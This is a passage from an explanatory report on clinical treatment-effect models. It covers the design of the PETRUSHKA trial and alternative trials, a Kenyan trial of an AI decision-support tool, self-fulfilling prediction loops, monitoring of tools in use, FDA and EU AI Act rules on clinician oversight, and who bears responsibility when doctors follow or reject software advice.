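The trial tested the model, the doctor and the patient together. It assigned the tool to patients at random, so hidden confounding cannot explain the difference in how many stopped treatment. Even if the model's causal assumptions were false and every difference it predicted between drugs were wrong, the trial would still be a fair test of what happens when doctors and patients use PETRUSHKA.

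Because the trial tested the model, clinician and patient together, it cannot show which part helped. The predictions may have matched patients to better drugs. Asking patients about side effects may have steered them away from drugs whose side effects they minded most. The conversation may have made them feel more involved and more willing to continue treatment. In an interview for HCPLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD*, Cipriani accepted that the trial could not separate these explanations.

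Another possible explanation is that the tool simply shifted prescribing from one set of drugs to another. In usual care, 52% of patients received sertraline, 15% citalopram and 9% fluoxetine. In the PETRUSHKA group, 81% received mirtazapine, escitalopram or vortioxetine. If most people tolerate those drugs better, a clinic could get much of the benefit by changing its usual first choice, without individual predictions. The same doubt arose in the heart failure study, where lowering every patient's dose did nearly as well as following the tailored rules.

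This matters a great deal to anyone who wants to cite PETRUSHKA as evidence that treatment-effect models work, but not much to a clinic deciding whether to use the tool as it is.

### Trials that could separate the explanations

A factorial trial would vary the parts independently. All patients using the tool would answer the same questions and see a list of three drugs, but the software would produce the list in four different ways. The percentages below are invented and show how many patients stop their drug within eight weeks:

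| | Average predictions for everyone | Personal predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking ignores preferences | 24% | 21% |
| Ranking uses preferences | 20% | 17% |

On these figures, if 27% stopped in usual care, three points of the ten-point gain would come from extra attention and a better standard choice of drugs, four from preferences and three from personal predictions. The group with preferences and average predictions is the most informative comparison for a treatment-effect model. The lists look alike, so neither patients nor doctors need to know which version they have.

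To detect a three-point effect of personal predictions with 80% power, a factorial trial would need about 5,700 patients across its four groups, more than ten times as many as the PETRUSHKA trial had. Cipriani also told HCPLive that such a trial would need a much larger sample. He said his team's next study will be double-blind and will examine whether shared decision-making is the active ingredient.

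Cluster randomization addresses a different problem by assigning doctors or clinics, rather than patients, to groups. When patients are randomized, one doctor may treat people in both groups. After seeing the tool suggest mirtazapine several times, the doctor may start prescribing it in usual care too, which would shrink the difference between the groups. Tomlinson and colleagues preferred to randomize patients because the tool's recommendation for one person does not carry over to the next, but a doctor can still pick up prescribing habits from seeing its recommendations.

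Benrimoh (2024) describes a cluster trial of another antidepressant tool, Aifred, in which neither patients nor the people rating their symptoms knew which group the patients were in. Cluster trials need more patients than individually randomized trials because patients who share a doctor tend to have similar outcomes. The required number is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of patients per doctor and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are. With 20 patients per doctor and a ρ of 0.05, the factor is 1.95. Cluster randomization alone would not separate the effects of prediction and preference, but different clinics could receive different versions of the tool to help separate them.

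In a third design, the doctor records a plan, the software then produces its recommendation, and the patient is randomly assigned to one of them only if the two differ. Patients for whom the two match would get the same drug either way, so they add no information about whether the doctor's plan or the model's recommendation is better.

Suppose the model and the doctor disagree about 30% of patients, and the model's choice lowers the chance of stopping treatment from 27% to 17% in that group. The gain across all patients is only three percentage points, and an ordinary trial would need about 6,600 people to detect it. A trial limited to the patients they disagree about would need about 530, which means recruiting roughly 1,800. But both the doctor and the patient must be willing to accept either drug. The design also tests the model's choices, not how doctors respond to advice. In the experiment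 with deliberately wrong antidepressant advice, clinicians gained little even from correct recommendations.

### Better plans without a measurable benefit

A trial in Kenya shows why studies of clinical decision tools must measure what happens to patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested AI Consult, a tool based on the language model GPT-4o. It reads the notes a clinician types during a visit and comments on possible errors. It does not estimate treatment effects, but the same question arises of whether better decisions lead to better health.

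The researchers randomized 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, at 16 clinics. Experts reviewed the records of 2,000 visits. Officers with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate treatment plan (adjusted odds ratio 1.71, 95% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.34). But treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it.

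Adjusting for clinic and clinical officer changed the estimate from slight harm to possible benefit (odds ratio 0.77, 0.55 to 1.08), probably because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 585 patients without the tool and 90 with it, while another contributed 24 without it and 329 with it. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool's effect per 1,000 patients lies between 13 fewer failures and one more, so a small benefit is still possible but a large one is unlikely.

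Several things could explain the gap between plans and outcomes. Treatment rarely failed in either group, so even excellent advice could have prevented few failures. A study would need more than 100,000 patients to confirm a modest effect on events as rare as hospital admission or death. The experts also judged written records, and a tool that comments on notes may improve the notes more than the care. Among patients with a fever, for example, about the same share received antibiotics in both groups.

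Officers also often did not follow good advice fully. The experts rated 92% of 1,000 serious alerts as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but officers followed 20% fully and 57% in part. The experts considered officers' decisions about whether to follow an alert justified in only 28% of cases.

The tool can still help individual patients. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, one clinical officer described how it helped her find a heart defect in an infant. A few such cases could matter enormously to the families without changing the failure rate across thousands of visits. The trial is a reason not to accept expert approval of a treatment-effect model's recommendations as proof that patients benefit.

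### Predictions that make themselves come true

A tool still needs checks after a successful trial, because drugs, patients and doctors' habits change. But once its advice influences treatment, new records no longer show what would have happened without that advice, so the usual measures of accuracy can be misleading.

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give a hypothetical example of radiotherapy for patients near the end of life. A hospital has been treating everyone. To avoid burdening patients who will soon die, it introduces a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only those with a good prognosis. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds it from the patients it helps. With invented numbers:

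| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing: alive at six months | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Fast-growing: alive at six months | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Model's area under the curve | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, but the model looks more accurate than before, so a team that monitored only accuracy would report an improvement.

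A model's accuracy can also fall because the model helps patients. If it flags patients at high risk of a heart attack and doctors treat them successfully, many of the predicted heart attacks will not occur, and a hospital might withdraw the model because it has become less accurate. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after adoption has made no useful difference, because either treatment stayed the same or it changed only for patients on whom it has no effect. Their proofs cover a simple setting in which doctors had previously treated everyone or no one, and the model divides patients into two groups.

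*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how such a prediction can become entrenched. If clinicians use a model's predictions to withhold ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, from patients with less than a 10% chance of survival, they won't find out when improved technology could save some of them. Even if a patient would have died with treatment, withholding it prevents clinicians from learning that. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* treats this loss of knowledge as a separate problem from the harm to the patient.

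These examples concern models that predict outcomes. A treatment-effect model avoids the mistake in the radiotherapy example if its estimates are right, because it recommends treatment for the patients who benefit from it. But it creates a version of the same problem for whoever updates it. Suppose half of the patients with a certain profile used to receive drug A and half drug B. The model recommends A, and soon 95% receive it. The other 5% receive B because their doctors saw a reason to override the advice. Overlap has nearly vanished and the few remaining comparisons are badly confounded, so retraining the model on these records could make it worse.

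### Monitoring a tool in use

Hospitals can prepare by running the software silently, so that it calculates a recommendation for every patient but nobody sees it. The validation team can check whether the data arrive correctly and on time, how often the recommendation differs from what doctors do, and whether some groups of patients receive unusual advice. Silent running also provides a record of outcomes without the advice, but that record is a poor baseline if care changes for other reasons when the software goes live. The team also cannot learn from silent running how doctors will respond to the advice.

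The preprint of *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) makes the same objection to before-and-after comparisons in general, and calls a cluster randomized trial the best way to show that deploying a model is safe. A hospital that plans to introduce software one ward at a time can get close to this with little extra effort by randomizing the order of the wards and comparing those that have the software with those still waiting.

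Once doctors can see the advice, the software should log their initial plan, the recommendation, the final decision and the reason for any override. The reasons are more useful than the share of advice that doctors follow, which does not measure quality. If doctors keep overriding a recommendation because patients are frail, and the model has no measure of frailty, then frailty may be a hidden confounder. An expert panel can also review a sample of overrides, as the Kenyan researchers did with alerts.

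Comparing the outcomes of patients whose doctors followed the advice with those whose doctors overrode it is unreliable, for the same reason that dose gaps misled researchers in sepsis. It is better to keep withholding the advice from a small random share of patients, provided that usual care is still acceptable for them. This preserves a fair comparison for as long as the software is in use.

Stopping rules, which set out in advance what would make the hospital switch the software off, are hard to write. Suppose 10% of patients are normally readmitted, 200 patients a month receive advice, and the hospital will stop if readmissions reach 14% in any month. Even if the software does no harm, there is about a 40% chance that readmissions will reach 14% in at least one month of the first year. If the true rate rises to 12%, they will reach 14% in only about one month in five. A higher limit produces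 fewer false alarms but detects harm later, so it makes sense to combine data from several months and to treat the first time the limit is reached as a reason to investigate.

Some events should trigger a pause before outcomes are known, such as a change in how the laboratory reports a result, a new drug that was not in the model's training data, or a sudden shift in the mix of recommendations. The rule should also name a person who can switch the software off without the supplier's agreement.

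## United States and European law: what clinician review is expected to do

Regulators in the United States and the European Union, as well as hospitals, help decide how much testing a treatment-effect model needs before doctors use it. Both jurisdictions rely partly on the clinician who reads the model's advice. In the United States, software can fall outside medical device law if clinicians can review the basis of its recommendations. EU law requires several safeguards for high-risk systems, including the clinician's power to override the software.

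### Four conditions in United States law

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. Developers of excluded software do not need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and devices. The software must meet all four of these conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns or signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
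2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when they decide about a patient.

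The conditions concern the software's intended purpose, so a new feature or a single marketing claim can change a product's legal status (Legal 500, *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company*, 2026).

The FDA issued guidance on 6 January 2026 explaining how it interprets the conditions, and replaced it on 29 January with the version transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) page lists the January guidance as final, and Legal 500 still treated it as current in November. The guidance is not binding, but developers can use it to see which products the FDA plans to regulate.

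Under the third condition, software may offer a list of treatments, even a ranked one, but not a specific treatment directive. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that recommends a single treatment when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that such software still fails the third condition, so the FDA could later decide to enforce the rules.

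Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. The FDA adds that automation bias increases when people must act quickly. The agency does not set a limit in hours. It would not enforce the device rules against software that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk from a few standard measurements, but it would if the software predicted an event in the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the guidance is unclear about the periods in between.

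For less urgent decisions, the FDA recommends that developers describe the inputs, the general method, the training data and the validation results in plain language. Doctors should be able to tell whether the data represent their own patients, and whether the model performs poorly or is untested in some groups. The software should also flag missing or unexpected values for the patient. Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA now expects less detail than in its 2022 guidance, because it accepts a summary of the method and warns against information overload.

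In two of the FDA's examples, whether a program counts as a device depends on what it discloses to doctors. One program ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies. It gives doctors the full study reports, summarizes the strength of each study and identifies the studies that best match the patient, so it can fall outside the device definition. Another program ranks depression treatments in much the same way but does not provide the full reports or identify the closest studies, so it is a device. The FDA's reasoning in these examples does not depend on whether either ranking is correct.

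### A diabetes drug chooser and a sepsis dosing system

One hypothetical product uses a patient's age, sex and routine blood tests to rank five types of diabetes drug by predicted HbA1c, and shows the trial evidence behind the ranking. A second hypothetical product reads data from bedside monitors and the laboratory every four hours, then recommends one dose of fluid and one of vasopressor.

| Condition | Diabetes drug chooser | Sepsis dosing system |
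|---|---|---|
| No images, signals or patterns | Probably met | Probably not met |
| Uses medical information | Probably met | Probably not met if the readings count as a pattern |
| Offers support, not a directive | Probably met | Probably not met |
| Basis open to independent review | Uncertain | Probably not met |

Small design changes could end the diabetes product's exemption. Adding readings from a continuous glucose monitor could do so, because the FDA treats those readings as a pattern, while single blood test results count as medical information. If the product displayed only the top-ranked drug, it would probably fail the third condition. The exception for a single appropriate option would rarely apply, because several diabetes drugs are usually reasonable.

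The fourth condition is harder to judge. In the FDA's cancer example, the doctor can read the studies that produced the ranking. A treatment-effect model combines data from many patients, so no single trial report explains its prediction for one patient. The FDA accepts statistical modelling and machine learning as methods, but the developer would have to display the trials and also explain the model and its validation.

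A drug company that distributed the chooser would face separate rules. According to Legal 500's *FDA Finalizes Guidance On Prescription Drug Use-related Software* (2026), the FDA announced on 20 October that it considers such software's output to be drug labelling if the output relates to the company's own products. This applies whether or not the software is a device.

For the sepsis product, the main uncertainty is how often measurements must be repeated to count as a pattern. The FDA's examples treat hourly heart rate and oxygen readings as a pattern, but not a daily blood test used to suggest several options for intravenous fluids. Four-hourly updates fall between the two, although using data from continuous monitors makes a pattern more likely. The developer could instead use daily tests and offer several options. That might be enough for software that advises on fluids on an ordinary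 ward, but decisions about vasopressor doses in septic shock are urgent, so the product would still fail the fourth condition, which is enough to make it a device.

PETRUSHKA would also raise the question of whether it gives recommendations to patients, because the doctor and patient look at its list together. The FDA treats software that gives recommendations to patients as a device, but it allows software for doctors to take patients' preferences into account.

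### High-risk software in the European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as predicting or treating disease. Software that informs treatment decisions must generally be assessed before sale by an independent organization, called a notified body. An AI system that needs this assessment is also high-risk under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence.

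The EU has no exemption for software that lets a clinician review the basis for its recommendations. The diabetes chooser might therefore be exempt from device regulation in the United States but count as a high-risk medical device in the EU.

The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

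| High-risk system | Examples | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act | Employment, education, access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, section A | Medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The later date would normally apply to both invented products. The same dates apply to the duties of hospitals and other users, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

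Medical devices may never have to meet these requirements in their present form. The industry association MedTech Europe reports in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that the Omnibus negotiators rejected an exemption for medical technology. But in December 2025 the European Commission had already proposed a separate revision of device law, which would keep AI medical devices within the scope of the AI Act but free them from its high-risk requirements (Petrie-Flom Center, 2026). The Commission could later restore some of those requirements, but had not proposed to do so by March 2026. The law firm Taylor Wessing, in *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, expects the revision of device law to become the main forum for settling how the two sets of rules fit together.

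### Oversight duties for developers and hospitals

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the developer must enable the people in charge of oversight to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it performs unexpectedly
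- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop the system safely

These duties could make a practical difference in the sepsis example, where a doctor must be able to reject a dose before a pump delivers it, and the screen should show when a blood pressure reading is several hours old. The duty on automation bias is weaker because it concerns only awareness. Doctors in the experiments followed wrong advice without feeling less confident, so a warning may not change what they do.

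Article 26 sets out the duties of deployers, the organizations that use a system. The European Commission's *Article 26* page states that a deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. A hospital would not meet this duty if it assigned the task to a junior doctor who could not change a prescription. The hospital must also follow the developer's instructions, ensure any input data it controls are relevant and representative, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

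If a hospital has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, the hospital must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities. It must also report serious incidents immediately. These rules work best for visible failures, such as a tenfold error in a dose. A hospital may have no reason to suspend a confounded model unless someone compares outcomes in large groups.

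### When clinicians can read the basis but cannot verify it

Neither the American condition nor the European duty solves hidden confounding. In the invented diabetes records described earlier, drug A appears to lower HbA1c by 5 mmol/mol more than drug B, although the true difference is 2. The records do not show which patients forget their tablets. A developer could disclose every input, the full formula, the number of patients and an excellent result from another region. All of this would look the same if the true difference were 5, so even a doctor who reviewed it carefully could not tell which number was right.

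The FDA says that inputs should not omit material information. A developer could read this as a reason to list known confounders missing from the data, and that list would help a doctor who knows why a colleague prefers one drug. But the FDA's recommended disclosures do not specifically include a sensitivity analysis or a comparison with a randomized trial.

Displaying trial evidence may not solve the problem either, because a trial can show that drug A works better than drug B on average without showing that the model can identify the patients who gain most. The diabetes product's screen should therefore state whether the trials tested the individual predictions or only the drugs.

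There is still a reasonable case for relying on disclosure and professional judgement. Doctors already use observational studies, guidelines and colleagues' opinions that no regulator has approved. They can examine the patient, know things missing from the database and are trained to weigh imperfect evidence. Software that reveals its data may be easier to question than a colleague's habit. Requiring a trial before sale would also delay useful tools, and a diabetes model could be missing the newest drugs by the time the trial ended. The Petrie-Flom Center reports that many companies similarly say overlapping rules slow innovation, raise costs and delay patients' access. Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software.

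This argument is strongest for the model for choosing diabetes drugs, because its predictions can draw on randomized trials, those drugs are already approved, and a poor choice is fairly easy to correct.

The argument for requiring evidence of benefit before software is sold is that a doctor treating one patient cannot tell when the estimated effect is wrong for the whole group, while a randomized trial can show whether patients do better with the software. Gonzalez and Newberger also question whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety, and warn that risk scores may harm patients if they are not properly validated.

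The FDA's rule on urgent decisions gives only partial protection, because extra time does not reveal hidden confounding. A doctor choosing a cancer treatment may have a week to study the software's basis and still be unable to check whether one of the drugs went mainly to healthier patients. Under the FDA's conditions, a program for that decision could avoid device regulation even if its estimates came entirely from routine records. A better test would also consider where the estimates came from and how serious and reversible a mistake would be. There is a strong case for requiring a comparison with a trial, or a trial of the software itself, when a model based on routine records guides a serious treatment decision.

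Classifying software as a device does not guarantee a randomized trial. European device law requires clinical evidence, but developers can often provide it without randomizing patients. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate devices based on generative AI. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's paper proposes laboratory-style benchmarking followed by confirmation in real or realistic clinical conditions. The second stage could range from a test on past records to a randomized trial. The FDA's paper does not set policy and concerns a different kind of software, but treatment-effect models can be tested in the same range of ways, and a test on past records provides the weakest evidence.

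Regulators also have to decide what happens when a developer retrains a model. A new trial for every update would be impractical, but an old trial may be weak evidence about a model that now gives different advice. Zipperling and colleagues call for a certification process that can adapt to retrained models.

### Responsibility for following or rejecting bad advice

In *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020), Habli, Lawton and Porter examine who is morally accountable, rather than legally liable, when AI software harms a patient. Many philosophers hold people responsible for an action only if they controlled it and understood it well enough, or if their lack of control was reckless or their ignorance negligent. A doctor who follows the software's sepsis recommendation controls the final decision but not how the software reached its recommendation, and may not understand how it did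 so.

Habli and colleagues describe a dilemma in which forming an independent opinion each time takes the doctor so long that the software adds little, while accepting its advice blindly weakens the doctor's control and understanding. The dilemma is real but somewhat overstated for slower decisions. A doctor using the diabetes chooser, for example, can check a patient's kidney function and preferences without recalculating the prediction. The dilemma is much harder to avoid when there is a new vasopressor dose to review every four hours.

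They argue that developers and safety engineers should share moral accountability, although none of the people involved fully meets the traditional conditions for it. They also want developers to keep updating the safety case, a document setting out the evidence that a system is safe, as hospitals learn how the system behaves in use.

The two conditions suggest a practical way to divide responsibility. A doctor who follows advice to give a drug despite a recorded allergy should answer for that decision, because the error was visible. If the advice was wrong because of a confounder missing from the training data, most of the responsibility lies with the developer and the hospital, who could have tested the model on groups of patients. A hospital that gives doctors no time to review advice also shares responsibility when they miss visible errors.

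Rejecting bad advice can also expose a doctor to blame. In the earlier example, the model recommends drug B, on which 50% of patients recover, over drug A, on which 60% do. If the doctor correctly chooses A, 40% of patients will still not recover, and the records will show that the doctor went against the software. Whether a doctor follows or rejects the advice, a short note of the reason, written at the time, would help others judge the decision by what the doctor knew rather than by the result.

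A court may also be unable to determine from statistics whether the advice probably caused a patient's harm. Of every 50 patients who do not recover on B, between 10 and all 50 would have recovered on A. The chance that the advice made the difference for any one of these patients is therefore between 20% and 100%, and even a perfect trial of the two drugs could not narrow that range.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, addresses part of this difficulty by allowing injured people to claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving negligence. They must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm, although courts can presume either point in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. If a treatment-effect model is confounded, a patient might be able to prove the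 defect with a later trial but still struggle to prove that it changed their own outcome.
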